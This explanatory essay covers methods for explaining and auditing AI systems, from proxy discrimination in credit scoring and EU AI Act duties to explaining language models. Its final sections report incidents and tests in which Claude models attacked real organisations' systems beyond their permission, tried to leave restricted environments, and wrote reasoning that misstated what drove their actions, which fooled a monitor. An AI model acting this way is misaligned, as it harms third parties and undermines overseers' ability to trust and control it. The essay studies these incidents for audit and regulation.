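Proxy discrimination means, roughly, using a neutral-looking feature as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) divides it into proxy capacity, which is how well someone could work out the characteristic from the feature, and proxy use, which is how much the feature affects the output. The postcode has considerable proxy capacity, and it determines the whole score. Neither fact explains why it predicts default.

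To find out, an examiner can compare the default rates of foreign-born and other borrowers within each postcode. Suppose the first lender has records of 300 past borrowers, half of them from postcode A. Both of the following patterns fit its overall default rates of 70% and 20%.

| Past borrowers | Number | Defaults if birthplace makes no difference | Defaults if only birthplace makes a difference |
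|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode A, foreign-born | 120 | 84 (70%) | 104 (87%) |
| Postcode A, born in the country | 30 | 21 (70%) | 1 (3%) |
| Elsewhere, foreign-born | 30 | 6 (20%) | 26 (87%) |
| Elsewhere, born in the country | 120 | 24 (20%) | 4 (3%) |

If birthplace makes no difference, the postcode predicts default equally well for everyone and isn't a proxy. If only birthplace makes a difference, the postcode predicts default only because it indicates who was probably born abroad. The second case fits a US Federal Reserve definition, cited in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), under which a proxy predicts the outcome only through its association with the protected group.

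The examiner also has to check whether the postcode still predicts default at all, using loans made or repaid since the employer reopened. The two checks together have five main results:

| Default rates within each postcode | Does the postcode still predict default? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both birthplaces | Yes, about as strongly as before | The postcode isn't a stand-in for birthplace. The gap in refusals remains, but the lender may be able to justify it. |
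| Same for both birthplaces | No, or only weakly | The postcode isn't a stand-in, but the lender has little left to justify the gap. |
| Differ by birthplace | Only until the examiner compares people with the same birthplace | This is the clearest evidence of proxy discrimination. |
| Differ by birthplace | Yes, even among people with the same birthplace | The postcode is partly a stand-in. The examiner has to work out how much it adds. |
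| Lower for foreign-born borrowers than for their neighbours | Yes | The score overstates the risk of foreign-born applicants, which weakens the justification for refusing them. |

The legal consequences depend on the kind of discrimination. In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse on grounds of a protected characteristic, and a lender generally can't justify it. Weerts and colleagues explain that using a proxy counts as direct discrimination only if the proxy has an "inextricable link" to the characteristic, as pregnancy has to sex. The postcode's link is much looser, since 10 of the 50 refused applicants were born in the country. The EU's highest court has also ruled that country of birth doesn't by itself show that someone belongs to an ethnic group.

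A complaint would therefore more likely allege indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The lender can defend such a rule if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so the default rates become central. They would hardly matter in a direct discrimination case. The same court barred insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

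US law has a similar defence, called business necessity. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) warns that companies can usually meet it by showing that the proxy predicts well. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a tougher, comparative test. If a model without the postcode predicts repayment equally well, the lender has a fairer way to get the same result. An examiner could ask the lender to try a model that replaces the postcode with applicants' current jobs and incomes. The case is harder when the alternative is fairer but slightly less accurate, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers develop limits for such cases over time.

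### How strong is the link, and how certain?

Checking hundreds of features against repayment records would take a long time. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes a quicker screen that needs no repayment records. It finds the value or range of a feature with the highest share of people from the protected group, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

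Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times more common that value must be inside the group than outside it to be flagged. In the loan case, 80% of foreign-born applicants live in postcode A, compared with 20% of the others, so the postcode would be flagged at any B up to 4. The formula makes the test equally strict for small and large groups. If only 5% of applicants were foreign-born, a postcode where they made up 17% of applicants would be just as revealing.

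Sharma leaves the choice of B to the lender, which is awkward when the lender is the one being examined. The screen would also give the same result for both patterns of default in the table above. It can pick out features to investigate, but an examiner needs repayment records to reach a finding.

In lending, examiners often don't know who belongs to which group. Sharma notes that they usually estimate it, often from surnames and addresses, and that this makes real proxies look weaker. If the suspected proxy is a postcode, the estimate also depends partly on the address, so the examiner would partly be comparing the postcode with itself.

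Small numbers are another obstacle. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that examiners should test differences statistically instead of comparing one figure with a fixed limit, because small groups produce false alarms. In the example, only 30 borrowers from postcode A were born in the country. If both groups there had a default rate of exactly 70%, the real rates could still differ by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

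Even a standard fairness test can give the wrong result. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines a test that measures how strongly a factor is linked to price, then checks whether that link changes when the protected characteristic is added to the calculation. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty in the change because it treats the two calculations as independent, although both use the same prices. Applied to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual formula flagged none. The corrected formula found a statistically significant change for all 34, and for 16 of them the change was also large enough to flag. Because the data were for zip codes rather than people, the results illustrate the method but don't establish whether any insurer's pricing is unfair.

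An examiner who ran this test on the loan scores would find nothing, because the postcode fully determines the score whether or not birthplace is in the calculation. The examiner would have to run it on defaults instead. Adding birthplace would then leave the 50-point gap between the postcodes unchanged if birthplace makes no difference, or reduce it to zero if only birthplace matters.

Huang and Hooker recommend three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. A firm passes only if the data show that any difference is within an agreed tolerance. A lender with 30 relevant records could not pass just because nobody had found a problem.

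### What each kind of access reveals

An examiner with only query access can enter applications and read the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum any auditor needs, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves. Querying every postcode would reveal the loan system's whole transition function, but queries can't cover every case in a larger system. They also can't show which borrowers repaid.

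The training data show what the system could have learned and how the lender defined a default. Later borrowers' repayment records show whether the relation found in the training data still holds. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe access to information about a system's development and use as "outside-the-box". They point out that it helps auditors trace problems to their source and choose better tests.

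An examiner with access to a system's internals can look for things that queries could easily miss. For example, a chatbot might adapt its answers to the user's politics. If nobody can tell the user's politics from the chatbot's internal states, it probably isn't adapting to them. An examiner could look for birthplace inside a complex loan model in the same way, and it would be reassuring not to find it. If the examiner did find it, that would prove little, because anything that encodes the postcode also partly encodes birthplace. The examiner would still have to alter that internal state and see whether the score changed.

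Explanations supplied by the party under examination can mislead, whether or not anyone intends them to. An examiner should therefore:

- query the system that the lender really uses, and check a sample of its scores against those in the decision records;
- choose the test cases, include real applications, and keep them secret until the test;
- recalculate any feature attributions, with a stated version and comparison group;
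- trace a sample of recorded defaults back to the original payments.

EU law gives regulators more than query access. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page on the AI Act, providers must give the authorities full access to documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing, where relevant and necessary for their work. The authorities can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

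This order is sensible for the loan case because the second lender's error is in its data, whereas source code shows how developers trained a model. However, the article doesn't mention repayments recorded after development. The examiner needs these to check whether the postcode still predicts default, and the supervisor may have to use its general powers to get them.

### What the AI Act requires

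The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it. Three of its articles require information that could help explain a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring system, but these duties won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

Article 11 is mainly for examiners. The European Commission's *Article 11* page states that the provider's technical documentation must give authorities what they need to assess whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which cover all three kinds of explanation:

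- **Input-output:** the expected output and the relevance of the different parameters.
- **Mechanistic:** the system's architecture and general logic.
- **Environmental:** the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices, where the data came from, and how people labelled them.

The labelling requirement could expose the second lender's mistake, but describing an assumption does not show that it is true. The annex also requires test results, including any potentially discriminatory impacts, and a plan for monitoring the system in use. A good plan for the loan system would include checking whether default rates in postcode A have changed.

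Article 13 covers the instructions that providers give to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* page requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable or appropriate, they must also include other items, such as the system's performance for particular groups and information that helps explain an output. Much of this calls for an input-output explanation. The requirement to include foreseeable circumstances also calls for some of the environmental explanation, since a provider that knew about the employer would have to mention it.

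Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, who are usually executors. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article does not require them to know why postcode A scores badly, but a loan officer without this environmental explanation can hardly judge when to override a score.

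Financial regulators in the United States put more weight on test results. Huang and Hooker report that New York's Department of Financial Services and Colorado's Division of Insurance require firms to show that their pricing systems don't discriminate. The two regulators specify statistics that correspond to a test for proxies and a comparison of prices for people with similar risks. A firm could write excellent documentation of the kind Annex IV requires and still fail these tests.

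### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten methods by how well they might support compliance. The researchers chose methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys had cited, including SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots (PDP). They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every score.

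A legal expert worked out which properties each part of the Act requires. Mandatory properties had a weight of 1, optional ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The final score is the average of the scores for faithfulness, robustness and level of detail. For Article 11, SHAP scored 0.87, 0.80 and 0.60 on these, which averages 0.76.

| Part of the Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
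| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | PDP (0.70) |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | PDP (0.65) |
| Article 86 | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |

RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to produce if-then rules, and Anchors finds a short rule that explains one output. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't change the methods' ranking. Sovrano and colleagues stress that the scores are for comparing the methods and don't prove compliance.

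Averaging can hide a serious weakness. Anchors came second for Article 86 because its top score for brevity offset the lowest possible score for stability, which the researchers classify as mandatory there. With such low stability, an applicant who asked twice about the same refusal might get two different rules.

The ranking also has only one entry for SHAP, although SHAP's two versions can give conflicting results for birthplace. More importantly, all ten methods produce input-output explanations. The ranking can help a provider choose a method, but none of them could supply the reasons, data sources and labelling procedures that Annex IV also requires.

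### Would a good track record be enough?

An examiner could reasonably care more about results than explanations. If a system has predicted repayment accurately and treated groups fairly for years, it may not matter whether anyone can explain it. Google made a related argument in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

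There is a strong case for judging a system by its results rather than by input-output explanations. A simple count of decisions shows that the lender refuses 80% of foreign-born applicants, which a list of feature attributions would not have revealed.

But a track record covers only the people and conditions it comes from. The lender's record includes no recent loans in postcode A, and the pneumonia model's record would no longer have applied once hospitals acted on its scores. A gap in outcomes also doesn't show what caused it, since the refusal rates are 80% and 20% whether or not the postcode stands in for birthplace.

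*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) provides some evidence that explanations can help a regulator. It simulates a lender whose credit model uses more than 500 features and a regulator who can see only a simple summary of the model. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator set limits using a general summary, and to almost zero when the summary focused on the features most closely related to group differences. Requiring a very simple model instead reduced the gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse.

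A regulator who can measure the gap could arguably limit it directly, without any summary. The simulation also doesn't test environmental explanations, but it does show that an explanation works better when the examiner has first decided what problem to look for.

Examiners should therefore start with outcome tests when the data exist. Most of the evidence for an environmental explanation comes from such tests, for example comparing default rates within each postcode. The explanation helps examiners choose the tests and decide how far to trust the results when conditions change.

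### When the explainer doesn't have the evidence

Many lenders buy their scoring systems. They must explain refusals to applicants, but the provider holds the training data and may be the only party that knows how its sources defined a default. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* distinguishes disclosure to authorities from disclosure to those who use a system, and the Act requires different amounts for each. The financial supervisor can inspect the training data, while the lender gets the instructions for use, which need to describe those data only "when appropriate". The provider may never learn that the employer has reopened, because the lender holds the later repayment records.

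Neither may know applicants' ethnic origin. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amended Act by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that a new Article 4a allows organisations to process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The article sets safeguards, such as deleting the data once the bias has been corrected, but doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

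The gap widens if the system is built on a general-purpose model from another company. Under the original wording of Article 75, an authority that can't get the information it needs about such a model can ask the EU's AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant. The 2026 amendments changed this article, so an authority should check the current text.

A lender can avoid some of these problems in its contract with the system's provider. The contract should require the provider to supply the repayment evidence that a refusal letter needs, and to let an examiner check it. It should also require the lender to send back repayment results so that the provider can update the system.

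A contract can't supply evidence that nobody has collected, such as how people in postcode A would repay now. The lender could find out by approving a fairly small random sample of them. If 30 of 100 such borrowers defaulted, the true default rate would probably be between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to show that a score of 0.7 is out of date.

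## Explaining language models and agents

Suppose a third lender gives each application, along with a covering letter from the applicant, to a language model that writes a recommendation. Nobody could list every possible input to this system, because applicants can write anything. The same letter may also get a different recommendation each time. The model may also be an agent, meaning it acts through other software over many steps, for example by looking up the applicant's employer and sending emails.

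People can still ask what such a system does with an input and why. Answering either question requires choices that explaining the one-line postcode table didn't.

### What f and f' become

For a language model, f gives the probability of every possible next piece of text, given all the text so far. Repeating this step produces a reply, and the same prompt can produce a huge range of replies. An explanation therefore has to pick one characteristic of the replies and report how often it occurs, for example that the model recommends refusal in 8 of 10 runs.

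An agent's input also includes the record of its earlier actions and their results, so tests of a single step can miss behaviour that builds up over hundreds of steps.

There are two candidates for f'. One is the relation that training rewarded, first between a text and its continuation, and later between a request and the replies that people or automatic checks score highly. The other is the relation the task requires, which for the lender is between applicants' circumstances and repayment. In the model's training text, letters that mention a divorce might often come before refusals, whether or not divorced people repay less. That pattern could explain the recommendation, but the lender would need repayment records to justify it.

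### Behavioural tests as documentation

Developers often publish a new model with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes several such tests of Claude models. In one, the model had to find a secret piece of information that it could reach only by going outside the systems it had permission to attack. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

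These rates are input-output explanations that cover a whole class of inputs. They don't predict how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke it. The outside systems in the test were simulated, and the models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described something in the situation as fake, so the test can't show how the models would act if they believed everything was real.

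Readers should also check the rates behind any summary. For a second test, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its restricted environment, but the accompanying chart shows a higher rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (70%), than for Mythos 5 (59%).

### Which words in the prompt mattered

A test rate doesn't explain a particular reply. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt counterfactual explanations to this purpose. Their method looks for the parts of a prompt without which a chosen characteristic would become rare:

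1. Choose a characteristic, a classifier that detects it in the output, and a threshold.
2. Run the prompt several times and score the outputs, for example by the share that have the characteristic. If the score isn't above the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
3. Replace one word with underscores, run the new prompt the same number of times, and score it. Repeat this for every word.
4. Report each word whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
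5. Try combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skip any that contain an explanation already found. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

If p(S) is the score of prompt S and t is the threshold, a set of words E is an explanation when

p(S) > t and p(S without E) < t,

and no smaller set within E would do. In a simple example, GPT-2, an old model, wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average. Without the word "horrible", they were positive on average, though many were still negative.

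The method takes a lot of computation. For a 12-word prompt with ten runs each time, the first four steps take 130 runs, and trying every pair of words could take 660 more.

Goethals and colleagues tested the method on two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first of three case studies, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier judged each story's political leaning. One headline was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Each model's stories leaned right in 8 of 10 runs. For LLaMA, masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0 of 10, but masking the word "to" also reduced it, to 1 of 10.

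The word "to" has no political leaning, so OLMo may have been reacting to the gap in the headline. DeGrave and colleagues' control for X-rays would help test this too. If blanking out almost any word has the same effect, no particular word explains the leaning.

Ten runs are also too few for borderline cases. If a prompt produces right-leaning stories 60% of the time, ten runs will give four or fewer about one time in six. In a ten-word headline, one or two words could therefore look like explanations by chance. Rerunning the prompts the method finds with a larger sample would reduce this risk.

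The researchers also checked whether the explanations were useful on new prompts, using OLMo:

| Characteristic | Comparison | Using the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning stories | 38.3% from random headlines | 49.8% from headlines rich in the 20 words that explanations named most, relative to their use |
| Right-leaning stories | 49.8% from those same headlines | 31.4% after synonyms replaced the 20 words |
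| Toxic text | 2.3% from prompts built on words from toxic prompts | 3.0% from prompts built on words in the explanations |
| Negative sentiment (average score) | 0.31 after rewording random sentences | 0.28 after rewording the sentences in the explanations |

The first two differences are statistically significant, so the words do matter across many headlines. The toxicity result could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 100 prompts of each type and the results varied widely. The sentiment gap is also small, perhaps partly because the randomly chosen sentence came from the explanation in 31.6% of cases.

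If a model leans the same way whatever the prompt, the method finds nothing, which suggests that the cause lies in the system rather than the wording.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) describes another method, which works more like LIME but measures how far the whole range of outputs shifts when the prompt changes. Both methods yield input-output explanations. At the third lender, they could show that the word "divorce" makes a refusal more likely, but not why.

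### Errors that follow from the training task

The environmental explanation in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the task of predicting the next word in internet text. The paper draws on Marr's computational level and on biology, where a species' abilities often reflect the problems its ancestors faced. The explanation predicts that models will do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones. It also predicts that they will do better when the correct answer is a common one, as they did in the experiment on counting to 29 and 30.

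The argument about common answers can be put in terms of Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model has to decode a message but has learned the code imperfectly. Judging by the code alone, it favours the right answer over a wrong one by 3 to 1, but the wrong answer is a sentence ten times as common as the right one. Multiplying these odds gives 10 to 3 in favour of the wrong answer. If the model had learned the code perfectly, it would rule out the wrong answer, however common that sentence was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's errors should follow this pattern, not that it does this calculation internally.

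Shift ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They are a good test because, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains, they separate how hard a task is from how often it appears in text. A shift of 13 is no simpler to decode than a shift of 2, but it is about 60 times as common online because people use it to hide spoilers.

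GPT-4 was much better at the common shift. It also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, compared with 13% when it was an unlikely one. For one message with a shift of 2, the right answer was "Well, if they don't come, so be it," but GPT-4 gave "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." The pattern also appeared in other tasks, such as reversing the order of a list of words, which GPT-4 did correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

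These results are for a 2023 model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early model that OpenAI had also trained to reason step by step. o1 did much better, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it wrote far more reasoning for the second-letter task, which is rarer. McCoy and colleagues conclude that an explanation of this kind has to cover every sort of training a system has had.

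Later reasoning models have almost solved the basic task. In *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 possible shifts, while GPT-4o decoded 79.5% with the same simple prompt. The test used only highly probable words, so it doesn't show whether the models still make more errors when the answer is unlikely. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that o4-mini's largest lead over GPT-4o was on a cipher that is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. Training in reasoning therefore seems to have made these models less dependent on familiarity with the task.

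The same idea has been harder to confirm for newer errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Missing knowledge can't explain all the errors, because between 36% and 80% of them came on questions where the model gave the right answer when asked about each scientist separately.

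Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in the training text override the deciding fact. They suggest that these associations link particular people to particular awards or institutions, but they couldn't measure how often such links appear in the training text, so this remains a hypothesis. A simple preference for famous names wouldn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at its higher setting, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% in the others.

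An explanation based on training can also look at how developers score answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make things up partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model that is 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer scored −0.5, the same guess would lose 0.2 points on average. The paper therefore recommends changing how existing tests are scored, and developers could do this and then check the effect.

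### Tracing an output to training examples

The training task may explain a kind of error, but someone who wants to explain one output may ask which documents it came from. The exact influence of a document z is

output after training with z − output after training without z.

The second lender can calculate this easily by removing the branch's faulty records and rebuilding the table, which lowers the score for postcode A. Nobody can retrain a large language model for every document, so tracing methods estimate the difference. Some compare how training on the document and training on the output would each change the model's parameters. If both would push the parameters in the same direction, the document probably made the output more likely. Other methods search the training text for passages similar to the output. This can find the source of copied wording, but the model might have written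 the same thing without that source.

Researchers can check an estimate's accuracy by training small models with and without certain documents and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. A method that passes this test on a small model may still fail on a large one, so it is safest to treat the documents it finds as leads. This is also because a pattern can be present in the training data without a particular model relying on it, as the sentence pairs containing "never" showed.

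Outsiders often can't take even the first step of examining a model's training text, because companies keep it secret. OLMo's is public. Goethals and colleagues suggest that names such as "Netanyahu" appear alongside strong political opinions in training data, and anyone could search OLMo's training text to check whether they do there.

The effects of a whole type of training are easier to test than those of a single document. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. In a simulated cybersecurity exercise, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models tested never did. This is strong evidence that such training can cause this behaviour, but it doesn't show that it caused any particular real incident.

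### The model's own reasons

A language model can also explain itself, either in answer to a question or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. What kind of explanation this is depends on what it says. Suppose the third lender's model writes one of these:

- "I recommended refusal because the letter mentions a divorce." If true, this is an input-output explanation. The lender can test it by deleting the divorce and running the model again several times.
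- "Divorced applicants repay less often." This could be part of an environmental explanation, but it requires repayment records and evidence that the recommendations follow the same pattern.
- "I estimated the applicant's income first and then compared it with the loan." This is a mechanistic explanation, which requires evidence about the steps inside the model.

None of these explanations is true just because the model wrote it. Human writing contains many plausible reasons for refusing a loan, so a model trained on it could produce one regardless of what led to the recommendation.

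Researchers can measure what a model's stated reasons leave out. They change one feature of the input, keep the cases in which the answer changes, and count how often the reasons mention that feature. If adding a mention of divorce to 100 letters changes 40 recommendations, and only 10 of those 40 explanations mention the divorce, the explanations omit it in 75% of the cases where it changed the answer. A model can also make the opposite error, repeatedly giving a reason that has no effect on what it does.

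### When models broke into real systems

Both errors matter in a case that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and the company later found a fourth incident. All four happened during security exercises that the same outside partner had built with fictional targets. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

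At first, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. To test the explanation, its researchers took the record of an incident up to a chosen point, edited it, and had the model continue from there many times. This resembles the prompt-counterfactual method, with the whole history of the exercise as the prompt.

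| Model | Change to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | No significant change |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | Always gave up its original plan, but looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which targets it could attack | Stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and 0% without one |
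| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with a fictional one | Stopped in 0% of runs, compared with 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | Stopped in every run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23% of runs, mostly by reading information |

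The models responded to different features of the situation, so "they thought it was a simulation" doesn't explain all of the incidents. Opus 4.7 responded to whether it had permission, and it had written in its reasoning that the target was real. The research model responded to evidence that a company was real, but did so reliably only when it had stated in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 discounted all but the plainest evidence, and a reminder lost much of its effect after a few more steps.

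The stated reasons were a poor guide to these differences. When the researchers reran key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's reasoning included doubts about who owned the target or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs, although a notice about permission greatly changed its behaviour. These two results come from different runs, so they don't show exactly how often the reasoning left out something that affected behaviour. Mythos 5's reasoning had the opposite problem, because it included a consideration that had little effect on what the model did. At one point, adding signs that the systems were real increased the share of runs in which it wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

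The context also affected how Mythos 5 judged evidence. When other copies of the model saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of those results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

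Taking such reasons at face value affects monitoring. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

### What remains unexplained

Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Much like the statement that the loan system is harsh on postcode A, these terms usefully describe patterns of behaviour but don't identify what in training produced them.

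Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in one stage of training and 2.0% late in it, so that stage doesn't seem to have encouraged it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model described its surroundings as simulated while treating reckless or dishonest actions as acceptable. Most of these episodes involved flawed tasks whose intended solution wasn't available, similar to some of the incidents. They could be part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that removing them would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave restricted environments more than others, but it hasn't confirmed this.

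It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 represented the systems as real while writing that they were simulated. The researchers used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated for 234 actions, and for 19% of these, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

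The configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Who needs what from the incident report

A business that uses Claude as an agent mainly needs an input-output explanation. It has to know which conditions make harmful actions more likely, how often newer models take them, and whether the safeguards in the product it uses would stop them. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but the experiments still suggest precautions, such as listing the systems an agent may touch, repeating the list during long tasks, and blocking access to everything else. The business could take these precautions without knowing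 what in training caused the behaviour.

An organisation whose systems a model entered first needs a factual record of when the model got in, what it read, changed or deleted, and whether it left anything behind. Tomsett and colleagues' roles don't quite cover this organisation, since nobody had meant to make a decision about it. The organisation may also ask why the model picked it. In the Opus 4.7 incident, a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. This environmental explanation of the choice of target would help the company judge whether it could happen again.

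A regulator has to decide whether the risk extends to other models and whether the developer's remedy will work. For both decisions, it needs the part of the environmental explanation that is still missing. Rates for newer models can show that the behaviour has become less common in tests, but without knowing the cause, the regulator can't tell whether the next round of training will bring it back. It therefore needs access to the training records, the full transcripts and the edited reruns, as well as the power to conduct its own reruns.

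Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to other transcripts and to staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify what its models wrote and did, so a regulator could ask METR to repeat the most important edits with its own wording and scoring method.
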